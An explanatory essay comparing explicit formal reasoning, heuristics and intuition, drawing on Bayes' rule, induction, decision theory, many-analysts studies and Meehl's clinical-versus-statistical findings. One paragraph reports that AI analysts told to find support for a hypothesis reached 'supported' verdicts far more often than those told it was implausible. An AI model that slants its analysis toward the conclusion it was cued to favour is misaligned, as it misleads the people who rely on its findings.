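# Does Making Assumptions Explicit Improve Reasoning? Formal Methods, Heuristics and Intuition Compared

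## What does it mean to reason from explicit assumptions?

Explicit reasoning is reasoning whose assumptions and steps the reasoner states, so that another person can inspect and repeat them. The usual alternative is intuition, in which a judgement comes to mind without steps the person can report. Statisticians, philosophers and psychologists have long asked which serves people better. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace saw hardly any conflict between the two, calling probability theory "nothing more than good sense reduced to a calculus" (quoted in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995, *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*). In the 1970s psychologists began to collect evidence that intuitive judgements often disagree with probability theory, and they have argued since about which of the two to trust, and when.

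In the standard example from medicine, a forty-year-old woman has a routine screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the result is positive. Judging by intuition, her doctor remembers that mammograms catch about 80% of breast cancers, concludes that she very probably has the disease, and prepares her for that diagnosis. The doctor could instead write down three assumptions: 1% of women screened at this age have breast cancer, the test is positive for 80% of those who have it, and it is positive for 9.6% of those who do not. On these figures, her chance of having cancer is about 7.8%, so the doctor would tell her that cancer is unlikely but that she needs further tests.

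### The mammogram calculation

The step from the three figures to 7.8% uses Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes. The rule turns a prior into a posterior. A prior is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before taking the evidence at hand into account, and a posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once Bayes' rule has taken that evidence into account. Write H for the hypothesis (she has cancer), E for the evidence (a positive mammogram) and P(E|H) for the probability of E if H is true. Then:

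P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not-H) × P(E|not-H)]

The top line is the chance that a woman has cancer and tests positive. The bottom line adds the chance that she tests positive without having cancer, so it covers every way of getting a positive result. With the figures put in:

P(H|E) = 0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 0.078

Counting people gives the same answer with less algebra. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* uses the example of 10,000 women screened for cancer. A hundred have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. So of the about 1,030 women who test positive, 80 have cancer, or roughly one in thirteen.

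Most people answer something like 80%. They confuse the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test, and ignore the 1% base rate. The physician David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 of 100 doctors had put the answer between 70% and 80%. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004), in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, point out that Eddy's survey was informal and used a detection rate of 79%, which makes the right answer 7.7%. When they tested German doctors more systematically, the most common answer was 90%, though Gigerenzer stresses how widely the answers varied. A UC San Diego lecture slide gives the split for 24 German doctors on a version whose correct answer is about 9%: eight said 10% or less, eight said between 50% and 80%, and eight said 90%. So "about 80%" fairly describes the common mistake, but some doctors get close to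 the right answer.

People still make this mistake. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students and asked how certain they were of each answer. On the breast cancer problem, 69% of the physicians and 91% of the students were wrong. Many had some confidence in their wrong answers, which outweighed the right ones when the researchers weighted answers by certainty.

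Answers to problems like the mammogram one depend heavily on how the figures are presented. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found that 18% of medical students' answers followed Bayes' rule when the figures were percentages, and 57% when they were counts of people. Sirock, Vogel and Seufert (*Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems*, 2026) trained 66 students, who scored 5.5 points out of 6 with a simple two-by-two table and 4.3 with the formula. In seven experiments with 4,909 people, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (*When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, 2024) found that counts led to better answers than percentages only when the problem was also clearly worded. They add that people come much closer to Bayes' rule when they learn the frequencies by seeing cases one at a time. The mammogram problem therefore tests how people handle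 a written summary of statistics, and is weaker evidence about the judgement of a doctor who has followed up thousands of results in person.

The calculation also doesn't make its inputs true. If this woman has a strong family history of the disease, 1% is the wrong prior for her. Changing the assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes is called sensitivity analysis. Here, a prior of 5% gives a posterior of about 30%. Hefter and colleagues repeat a starker example from Germany's public health institute, about a rapid test for the virus that causes COVID-19. The test detected 80% of infections and wrongly flagged 2% of healthy people. A positive result meant a 2% chance of infection when 5 people in 10,000 were infected, and an 81.6% chance when 1,000 in 10,000 were.

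In screening, the prior comes from counting patients. Many questions offer nothing to count, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a prior the problem of the priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians also want belief spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is reason to favour some.

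### What an assumption is

An assumption is something that a conclusion depends on and that the reasoner accepts without arguing for it at that point. The doctor's three figures are assumptions, and so are some things the doctor never wrote down, such as that the laboratory did not mix up two patients' X-rays.

In *What is an Assumption?*, Delin, Chittleborough and Delin (1994) propose that an unstated assumption is a limit on what a person considers, not a sentence stored in the head. A person boiling an egg assumes that it will not explode, that the stove will not fly away, and countless other things, but nobody stores a list of them. Someone who tries to make four equilateral triangles out of six matchsticks, and decides that it can't be done, has assumed that the answer must lie flat on the table, when it is actually a pyramid. The thought "it must be flat" never occurred to them, and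 if it had, they would probably have solved the puzzle.

On this view, finding one's own assumptions takes imagination more than honesty, and the Adelaide group has some evidence for that. One of them gave 30 people the nine-dot puzzle, which asks for four connected straight lines through a square of nine dots. Most people get stuck because they keep their lines inside the square. After a minute, half of the participants were told that a false assumption was blocking them, but they took almost exactly as long as the rest. In a later experiment with seven puzzles, it did not help to warn people at the start of each one to watch for false assumptions. These were small, informal tests and could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, people can know that they are making a hidden assumption without knowing which one it is, and a written list can include only the assumptions its author noticed.

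Delin and colleagues also borrow the philosopher Robert Ennis's distinction between used assumptions, which the reasoner actually made, and needed assumptions, which the argument requires to be sound. The 80% answer to the mammogram problem needs an assumption that doctors who give that answer have almost certainly never considered. Given the test's two error rates, 80% is correct only for a woman whose chance of cancer before the test was about 32%.

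### Four contrasts that come apart

Arguments about "formal" and "intuitive" thinking tend to conflate four contrasts. The first is whether the reasoner states the assumptions. The second is whether a fixed formula, table or algorithm combines the facts (mechanical prediction) or a person combines them in the head without a fixed rule (holistic judgement, which the older literature calls clinical judgement). The third is whether the procedure is complex or simple, and the fourth is whether the thinking is slow or fast. Real cases rarely fit the stereotype that formal reasoning has stated assumptions and is mechanical, complex and slow, while intuition is the opposite in all four respects.

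Gigerenzer and Todd's *Fast and Frugal Heuristics* describes a checklist for heart attack patients. A San Diego hospital measured up to 19 things about each patient on arrival, but the checklist asks at most three questions. If systolic blood pressure is below 91, the patient is at high risk and the questions stop. If not, a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk. For an older patient, the answer depends on whether the heart is beating abnormally fast. Anyone can read this rule, repeat it and dispute the cut-offs, so it is as explicit as Bayes' rule. It is also simple enough for a doctor to run through in seconds.

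The checklist is a heuristic, a simple procedure that ignores part of the available information. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as processes that may be conscious or unconscious, so the word covers procedures followed from a printed card as well as the gut reactions people often use it to mean.

Charles Darwin's notes on whether to marry, which Gigerenzer and Todd reprint, show that stating reasons is different from calculating a decision from them. Darwin listed considerations in two columns, including children, a companion in old age, the loss of time, and less money for books. Under the first column he wrote "Marry – Marry – Marry Q. E. D." He wrote down his reasons but not how he weighed them, so a reader who gave them different weights could reach the opposite conclusion from the same list.

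An expert's judgment at a glance is fast and unstated, but it need not be simple. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, confirmed that radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second can tell normal from abnormal better than chance, though the signal was weak. They can do this even when the image contains no visible lump. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* suggests that the impression may come from texture across the whole image. If so, the glance draws on far more information than the three-question checklist does. This fits the psychologist Gary Klein's view, in *Insight* (2011), that intuition comes from tacit knowledge built up through experience, whose origins people cannot trace.

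Slow thought can go wrong too. One of the German doctors in Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's study, whom they call Dr. Average, was a clinic director with 32 years of practice. He laboured over the mammogram problem, at first refusing to make notes, then making some but not letting the interviewer see them. He answered 90%, having added the 80% detection rate to the false-positive rate, which he rounded to 10%. "Oh, what nonsense," he remarked. His arithmetic was deliberate, but his answer was further from the truth than the usual intuitive one.

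### What "improves" could mean

Whether explicit assumptions improve reasoning depends on what counts as an improvement, and there are at least three candidates.

Better reasoning can mean more accurate beliefs. For probabilities, a common test is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Of all the things a forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% should happen. Accuracy also requires telling cases apart. If 1% of women at screening have cancer, a doctor who ignored the mammograms and told every woman her chance was 1% would be perfectly calibrated, but the estimates would not help distinguish the women who have cancer from those who do not.

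Improvement can also mean better decisions after accounting for the time and effort that reasoning takes. Waiting for all 19 measurements might give a doctor a more accurate picture of a heart attack patient, but the delay might kill him. Gigerenzer and Todd also argue that Darwin might have needed years of research to work out the probability and value of every consequence of marriage, which would have taken time from his work on barnacles. Sometimes a more accurate belief doesn't change the decision. If a clinic sends every woman with a positive mammogram for further tests, estimates of 7.8% and 80% for her chance of cancer lead to the same next appointment, although they make for very different conversations beforehand.

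The remaining candidate is that others can find and correct errors more easily. LessWrong, a forum, treats this as the main advantage of explicit reasoning in its entry on the subject, because many people can criticize reasoning that has been recorded. The entry grants that explicit reasoning is not always the best way to think. If Dr. Average gives only his answer of 90%, a critic can't tell where he went wrong. Once he says he added the two rates, anyone can see the error, because by that method a test with more false alarms would give a higher probability of cancer. Unstated judgements can also be checked, but only from outside. *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* describes one such check, in which 39 radiologists saw the same images for half a second on two occasions. Only 13 agreed with their own earlier impressions well enough to meet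 the minimum standard for reliability. The check revealed a fault but did not show any of the radiologists which step to correct.

These goals can conflict. A doctor who applies the 1% prior to a woman with an obvious lump will get a badly wrong answer, but any colleague could quickly see and correct the error in the reasoning. An experienced colleague who just feels worried about her may quickly reach the right answer without being able to explain it.

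### The main camps

Bayesians hold that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and that people should update them on new evidence using Bayes' rule. Advocates of mechanical prediction want a fixed rule, where one exists, to replace the expert in combining the facts. The heuristics-and-biases school, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded, studies the systematic errors that mental shortcuts produce. Gigerenzer, Todd and others who speak of ecological rationality judge a shortcut by how well it suits the environment where it is used, and defend very simple rules such as take-the-best, which bases a decision on a single good reason. Researchers in naturalistic decision making, such as Klein, study how experienced people decide in the field and tend to respect those people's intuitions. Kahneman and Klein compared their two schools in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*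 (2009). Some writers, such as Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex, defend calculating even with invented probabilities, which critics regard as false precision.

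## Can any judgement do without hidden assumptions?

Writers who favour explicit reasoning often begin by arguing that any judgement that goes beyond what people have already observed depends on assumptions. On this view, a doctor who trusts instinct makes assumptions just as surely as a colleague who uses a formula, but the colleague has written them down. The claim that assumptions are unavoidable is very strong, and parts of it have been proved mathematically. The conclusion that people should therefore state their assumptions needs more support than it usually gets.

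### Hume's problem of induction

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic example of a hidden assumption in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume asked why people expect bread to nourish them tomorrow, when their experience covers only bread they have already eaten. They need a further premise, roughly that the future will resemble the past, and Hume argued that nobody can support it without circular reasoning. Logic cannot prove it, because a world whose regularities stop at midnight involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, since anyone who concludes that the future will resemble the past because it always has so far is already relying on the premise.

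Hume thought people make such inferences from custom, as animals do, and that no argument supports the custom. He did not advise them to stop. The doctor in the mammogram example makes the same kind of inference by applying a 1% base rate, which comes from women screened in earlier years, to a woman who arrives today. Writing the rate down does not justify applying it to her.

The premise is also vaguer than it looks, because the future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. Nelson Goodman pressed this difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The doctor expects past cancer rates to hold for women of the same age, but would not sort patients by the first letter of their surnames. People who argue about each other's assumptions usually disagree about which resemblances to count on, and hardly ever about whether nature is uniform.

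### No free lunch

In 1996 the machine learning theorist David Wolpert turned a version of Hume's point into a theorem, known as "no free lunch". In a toy version, someone lands on an island with three kinds of mushroom, each either safe (S) or poisonous (P). They learn the true labels of the first two kinds and have to predict the third. The three kinds can be labelled in eight ways. The table scores two opposite rules on all eight. One rule is to predict that the third kind has the same label as the second, and the other is to predict that it has the opposite label.

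| True labels | "Same as the second" | "Opposite of the second" |
|---|---|---|
| S S S | S, right | P, wrong |
| S S P | S, wrong | P, right |
| S P S | P, wrong | S, right |
| S P P | P, right | S, wrong |
| P S S | S, right | P, wrong |
| P S P | S, wrong | P, right |
| P P S | P, wrong | S, right |
| P P P | P, right | S, wrong |
| Score | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

No other rule would do better. Once the first two labels are known, two labellings remain, and they differ only in the third label. Any rule has the same information for both, so it makes the same prediction and is right for one and wrong for the other. Wolpert proved the same result for any number of cases, provided that the score counts only unseen cases and every labelling gets equal weight.

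Equal weighting amounts to a prior on which each label is a separate coin toss, so the first two mushrooms carry no information about the third. The islander might instead think that mushrooms in one place tend to be alike, and give "all safe" and "all poisonous" a probability of 30% each, with the other six labellings sharing the remaining 40%. This change of assumption alone makes "same as the second" right 73% of the time and "opposite" right 27% of the time.

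So the theorem shows that a method which beats chance on unseen cases does so because the world happens to suit it, not that all methods are equally good in the actual world. In the terms that Delin and colleagues borrowed from Ennis, Wolpert's result establishes that every successful method has "needed" assumptions, but leaves open whether the person who relies on it has "used" any. For example, a forager with a lucky habit can do well for years without thinking about how mushroom labels cluster.

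In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz tries to answer Hume's problem of induction with mathematical results about forecasters who track several competing methods and give more weight to those that have done well. Over a long run, such a forecaster's average score comes close to that of the best method in the set, whatever the sequence of events, so the guarantee needs no assumption about nature. But the guarantee is relative to the methods available, so if none of them does better than chance, neither will the forecaster. And because it holds only over a long run, it doesn't help a doctor who has one decision to make about one patient.

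### Dutch books and undominated rules

Bayesians have two arguments that seem to go further and show that anyone who avoids a certain kind of foolishness must reason as if they had started from a prior.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the Dutch book argument in the 1920s and 1930s. It treats a degree of belief as a fair betting price, so someone who is 60% sure of a claim should be willing to buy or sell, for £60, a ticket that pays £100 if the claim is true. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure that a patient has cancer and also 60% sure that she does not. A bookmaker can sell the doctor both tickets for £120, and exactly one of them will pay out, so the doctor loses £20 whether or not the patient has cancer. In general, some combination of bets guarantees a loss if and only if the prices break the laws of probability.

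The bookmaker can trap someone only if they name a single price for each claim and will trade in either direction, the stakes are small enough that each pound matters equally, and bets that are fair one at a time stay fair as a package. Someone who would buy the cancer ticket at £30 but sell it only at £60 has no single probability for cancer, and the bookmaker cannot trap them. Many Bayesians reply that the betting only dramatises the real fault, which is valuing the same thing in two different ways. That seems right for the doctor with two 60% beliefs, but having no exact price is less obviously a fault.

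Even when the conditions hold, the theorem only constrains how a person's probabilities fit together. A doctor who went from 32% before the mammogram to 80% after it is as safe from a sure loss to the bookmaker as one who went from 1% to 7.8%. David Lewis devised a separate argument for the step from prior to posterior, but it applies only to people who decide in advance how they will respond to each possible piece of evidence.

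In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem, which concerns rules for acting on data and does not rely on betting. Suppose a clinic has to decide which screened women to send for further tests and, for illustration, that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as sending a healthy woman for unnecessary tests. With the error rates from the mammogram example, the average losses are as follows.

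| Rule | Loss if she has cancer | Loss if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Test everyone further | 0 | 1 |
| Test only the positives | 4 | 0.096 |
| Test only the negatives | 16 | 0.904 |
| Test no one | 20 | 0 |

Testing only the negatives is a dominated rule, because testing only the positives loses less whether or not the woman has cancer. No rule in the table dominates any of the other three. Wald proved that in a problem like this, every undominated rule minimises expected loss for *some* prior. To see why, we can plot each rule as a point, with its loss if the woman has cancer on one axis and its loss if she doesn't on the other. A clinic can also choose between two rules by tossing a weighted coin, which gives it every point on the line between them, so the available points fill a shape with no dents. The undominated rules lie along the lower-left edge, where a straight line can touch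 the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the ratio of the two prior probabilities.

This simple form of the theorem requires a finite list of possible states of the world, known error rates and agreed losses. With infinitely many states, the theorem must also include limits of such rules, and the mathematics gets harder.

The clinic example also shows that acting "as if it had a prior" can mean very little. Testing only the positives has an expected loss of 4p + 0.096(1 − p), where p is the prior probability of cancer. That is lower than the loss from testing everyone if p is below about 18%, and lower than the loss from testing no one if p is above about 0.6%. So a clinic with this policy acts as if its prior were anywhere between about 0.6% and 18%. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless test, the range moves to between 0.12% and 4.3%. An observer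 who saw only the policy could not tell whether the clinic thinks cancer is rare but very bad to miss, thinks it is more common but less bad to miss, or simply copied the policy from a nearby hospital.

So Wald's theorem does not show that anyone holds the prior that would justify their behaviour, or that they should calculate with it. Some heuristics match Bayesian inference with extreme priors, but a person can use them without having heard of a prior. Being undominated is also a weak requirement, since even a policy of never testing anyone meets it.

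*Against strong bayesianism*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates the practical side of this point with an invented dialogue. Alice, who takes things literally, tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to consider every sceptical hypothesis she can think of, compute her probabilities to as many digits as possible, and stop testing her ideas with advance predictions, since an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from them. Bob the Bayesian keeps telling her to use common sense instead. The essay concludes that good habits, such as starting from base rates, should be justified on their own merits rather than by proofs about unlimited reasoners. One reader's comment makes a fair reply by comparing Bayesian theory to optics, which will not sharpen anyone's eyes but can tell them that a line which looks bent is really straight.

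### Choices under the carpet

In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good accused frequentists of sweeping their subjective judgements under the carpet. Frequentists judge a statistical method by how often it would lead to error over many repeated uses, and they avoid assigning priors to hypotheses. They have often presented this approach as more objective. But a researcher who tests a drug without stating any prior still has to choose which patients to exclude, which outcome to measure, what shape of equation to fit and how strong a result must be to count.

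The philosopher Deborah Mayo, once Good's colleague, answers the charge in *(Full) Excerpt of Excursion 4 Tour I* (2019). She grants that anybody can put "agent x judges that" in front of any sentence, and argues that the prefix therefore cannot help separate claims that have survived serious testing from claims that nobody has properly probed. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that exposing a judgement discredits it. The case for disclosure still holds, because a critic who wants to probe a claim has to know which choices went into it.

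Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian statistician, wrote in *Against overly restrictive definitions* (2014) that the probabilities in his Bayesian work are no more subjective than the standard equations in frequentist textbooks. In his view, every science mixes human choices with questions about an objective reality. Mayo and Gelman disagree about much, but neither claims to work without judgement.

*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) extends Good's argument from statistics to everyday forecasting. Joshua Epstein builds computer simulations of epidemics and other social processes. When people ask why anyone should bother, as they often do, his favourite answer is "You are a modeler." He argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic will spread is running a model, but usually an implicit one, with hidden assumptions, untested consistency, unknown consequences and an unknown relation to the data. When critics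 ask whether he can validate his model, he asks, "Can you validate yours?" He can at least write his down, so other people can rerun it, compare it with past epidemics, and vary its inputs over a huge range to find out which ones matter. Epstein claims only that this makes unavoidable policy judgements "more considered", not that it replaces them.

His argument works well against a critic who rejects a simulation merely because it contains assumptions. But he doesn't examine the word "model" closely enough. If unstated assumptions are mostly limits on what a person considers, as Delin and colleagues propose, then a forecaster who pictures an epidemic does not have a finished model in mind to write down. Writing one means building something new, which may leave out things the forecaster would have considered. Researchers can also check intuitive forecasts against the data by recording them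 and scoring them later.

Stating assumptions also makes work easier to attack. Gelman's 2019 blog post *How statistics is used to crush (scientific) dissent* opens with this complaint from a reader named Lakeland. Bayesians who model how a process works must commit to many details, Lakeland writes, and "it's easy to argue that some specific structural assumption might be wrong". A procedure that its users call "model free" is much harder to attack. In Lakeland's view, this lets people with political power dismiss unwelcome work.

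Gelman agrees in his reply, but adds that researchers who do bad science feel crushed by statistics too. Journals demanded statistically significant results, the researchers ran analysis after analysis until they got one, and then methodologists told them that the result did not count. A commenter who works on causal inference raises a more basic objection. To compare two drugs, a researcher needs to know everything that doctors consider when they choose between them, but not how either drug works in the body. Such an analysis has fewer stated assumptions because it depends on fewer things, not because any are hidden. Gelman gives an example from his own work on the electoral advantage of sitting politicians, where the conclusion held if *either* of two assumptions was roughly true.

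Every method assumes something, but these examples show that some assume much less than others. Good's and Epstein's arguments can obscure this difference. A short list of assumptions may mean that the method assumes little or that the author has hidden some assumptions, and a reader has to look closely to find out which.

### What formal models leave out

Writing a model down leaves some of its assumptions hidden. L. J. Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave Bayesian decision theory its standard form, openly acknowledged this. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two states of the egg and three acts give six outcomes, ranging from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five wasted eggs. The cook assigns a probability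 to "rotten" and a value to each outcome, and under the theory these determine the best act.

Savage called such a simplified problem a small world. In the grand world, the egg might look perfect but carry salmonella, or the guests might dislike omelettes. Whoever set up the problem left those possibilities out, and the calculation cannot restore them because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the possibilities already listed. Savage admitted that he could not give precise rules for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might always depend on judgement and experience. This choice is one source of model uncertainty, and it is also why people worry that a long chain of estimates may be missing a factor.

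Lewis Carroll found a gap of a different kind. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles expects the Tortoise to accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise declines because it has not yet granted that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as premise C. The Tortoise accepts C, but points out that it has not yet granted that if A, B *and* C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as premise D, and the list of premises keeps growing in the same way.

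The usual moral of Carroll's regress is that a rule for drawing conclusions cannot work as one more premise. At some point the reasoner just has to draw the conclusion. If a doctor writes "update by Bayes' rule" beneath the three figures, somebody still has to do the calculation. The regress shows that nobody could finish stating *everything* that a conclusion depends on, though it does not reveal a dubious hidden belief behind every proof.

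The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that much of what people know cannot be put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). A cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall along a curve whose sharpness depends on the tilt and on the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not stop a beginner from falling off. Polanyi also described medical students learning to read chest X-rays. At first they can see only the heart and the ribs while the expert talks about shadows between them, but after some weeks of looking and listening they begin to see what the expert sees.

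Polanyi's example applies to the mammogram calculation, which contains a tacit judgement. The test is "positive" because a radiologist looked at a picture and recognised something, very likely without being able to say exactly what. But an assumption about how reliable a judgement is can be fully explicit even when the judgement itself is tacit. The 80% detection rate and the 9.6% false-positive rate measure how well the radiologist's skill works, and the doctor can state, check and revise them without the radiologist having to explain that skill.

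### Twenty-nine teams and one data set

If formal methods left little to unstated judgement, competent analysts with the same data and the same question should get much the same answer. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 29 teams, 61 analysts in total. Every team received the same records of 2,053 soccer players and the 3,147 referees they had met in their careers, and was asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

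The teams' median answer was an odds ratio of 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position, height or age. Neither the teams' expertise nor their initial beliefs explained much of the spread, and analyses that other teams rated highly varied as much as the rest.

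The full range overstates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates were extremely imprecise and 24 of the 29 fell between 1.02 and 1.48. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) stresses that estimates from a single data set are not independent, so the 20 positive results are not 20 separate pieces of evidence. Still, someone who read only one team's report would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of reading that there was no significant link.

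Much of the trouble came from the ambiguity of the question. "Are dark-skinned players more likely to get red cards?" could mean whether there is a raw difference between the two groups, or whether referees treat players differently when they play the same position and behave in the same way. Two sociologists who later reanalysed the data argued that the teams had answered at least four different questions. They chose the question of racial bias, worked out which adjustments made sense for it, and ran all 486 versions of the analysis they considered reasonable. Every estimate was above 1, and the standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams. So one unstated assumption, about what the question meant, could account for much of the spread. The sociologists still did not trust their own result, because they calculated that an unmeasured factor with quite weak links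 to skin tone and red cards, such as the exact minutes each player spent on the field, would be enough to make it insignificant.

The soccer project also provides some of the best evidence in favour of stating assumptions. Once the teams could read each other's methods, one team leader realised that adjusting for a player's club and league might be producing the null results. The data recorded only each player's club at the time of collection but counted red cards from his whole career, so the adjustment was hard to defend. No one could have found this problem from the teams' conclusions alone. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used this adjustment to rerun their models without it. The team leaders' opinions on the original question were also much closer together after the teams had discussed all the results than when they submitted their final analyses.

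Later projects have tried to identify the sources of the variation. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had 146 teams estimate three times how a US immigration programme affected full-time work. When the teams chose their own methods, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. When the organisers specified the research design, the span rose to 4.0, largely because some teams did not follow the specification. When the organisers also supplied cleaned data, the span fell to 2.4, although the fall was not statistically significant. Cleaning data involves many small decisions about whom to drop and how to define a variable, and researchers seldom discuss them in print.

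The soccer question may have been unusually contentious. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this problem by sampling 100 published studies and having at least five researchers reanalyse one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes were less stable, with only 34% of estimates very close to the original. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data, which leave the analyst more choices. This is the fairest estimate so far of how much hidden choices matter in published social science. They usually don't change the direction of a finding, but they quite often change its size.

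AI systems have made such exercises easy to run. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran about 5,000 automated analyses of three data sets, including the soccer one, and specified in advance the exact quantity to estimate. The results still varied widely, even among the 67% of runs that passed an automated check for validity. AI analysts told to look for support for the hypothesis reached "supported" verdicts more often than those told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the data set. Each of those reports could set out every step of its analysis and still omit how the analyst came to choose those steps, which is what a reader most needs to know.

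Treating all the alternative analyses as equally good would be a mistake. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) covers AI reanalyses of ten papers, and for each paper the alternative that overturned a conclusion passed an independent validity check. Human experts were stricter in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), where they closely examined five alternatives flagged by an AI system. They thought the two that appeared to change the findings in important ways were probably less defensible than the original analyses. The other three only qualified the conclusions slightly. Five cases are too few to support much more than a warning against counting alternatives without weighing them.

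Published methods are also often less explicit than they look. In *Code sharing and reproducibility in survey-based social research*, Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg tried to reproduce 699 results from 100 articles that use a large European survey. They matched only about half of the numbers, according to LMU Munich, where they work. In 23% of cases, they failed because the materials were incomplete or poorly documented. Many of the other discrepancies were small.

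### From "unavoidable" to "worth stating"

All judgements depend on assumptions, so the common objection that a formal model makes assumptions is not by itself a reason to prefer a gut feeling. But it does not follow that people should state their assumptions. Every speaker relies on grammar, yet few would speak better if they parsed each sentence aloud. Showing that assumptions are worth stating requires several more premises about people, any of which could be false.

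One is that people can state the assumptions that matter. The soccer teams stated which factors they had adjusted for, but most did not say which question they thought they were answering, probably because they had not noticed that there was more than one.

The written version also has to be at least as good as the judgement it replaces. Polanyi's cyclist would ride worse by consulting the formula. A forecaster who replaces a detailed but unspoken sense of a situation with a four-input model may gain clarity and lose accuracy, and we can't determine which effect is larger from a theorem about priors.

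Somebody also has to read the assumptions, without simply marking down whoever disclosed the most. The soccer project met this condition unusually well. Every team had to disclose its methods, the reviewers knew the data in detail, and nobody needed a significant result to publish. When only one side discloses its assumptions, Lakeland's complaint applies, and a sensible person might prefer not to disclose theirs. Readers can correct for this by asking the other side what its own conclusion depends on.

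Finally, stating an assumption has to be worth the effort, and nobody could list them all. The assumptions most worth stating are both doubtful and able to change the answer. In the mammogram example, a modest change in the base rate greatly changes the woman's chance of cancer, so the doctor should state the base rate. A one-in-a-hundred chance that the laboratory swapped two patients' X-rays barely changes the estimate, so the doctor can safely leave it out.

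## Do formulas predict better than experts given the same facts?

For almost a century, psychologists have tested whether formulas, one kind of written method, predict as well as expert judgement. They give an expert and a formula the same facts about a person, then compare both predictions with what happens. The formula usually does at least as well as the expert. Researchers still disagree about why, and about how widely the finding applies.

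### Meehl's question and his ground rules

The earliest known comparison concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and work record, and gave each man a point for every fact in his favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the results: of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended, and of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did. With a cut-off at ten points, the count was correct for 86% of the men it marked as safe and 51% of those it marked as risky. One prison psychiatrist scored 85% and 30% on the same two measures, and another scored 80% and 51%. The psychiatrists had an easier task, because they could leave doubtful cases undecided, while the count classified everyone.

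In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing how accurately formulas and experts predict when both have the same fixed set of facts and must choose from a short list of possible outcomes. The expert did not clearly win in any of them, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

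A formula can include human impressions, because Meehl's question is only about how to combine facts. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman rated patients with schizophrenia on 30 points before they had electroshock therapy. The points ranged from fairly plain facts, such as how long the illness had lasted, to highly interpretive ones, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman chose the weights by judgement, guided by earlier studies. Based on the figures that Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale correctly predicted the results for roughly 81% of the 343 patients, and the hospital's psychiatrists did so for about 45%. The staff who assessed the results probably knew what their colleagues had predicted, which would tend to favour the psychiatrists.

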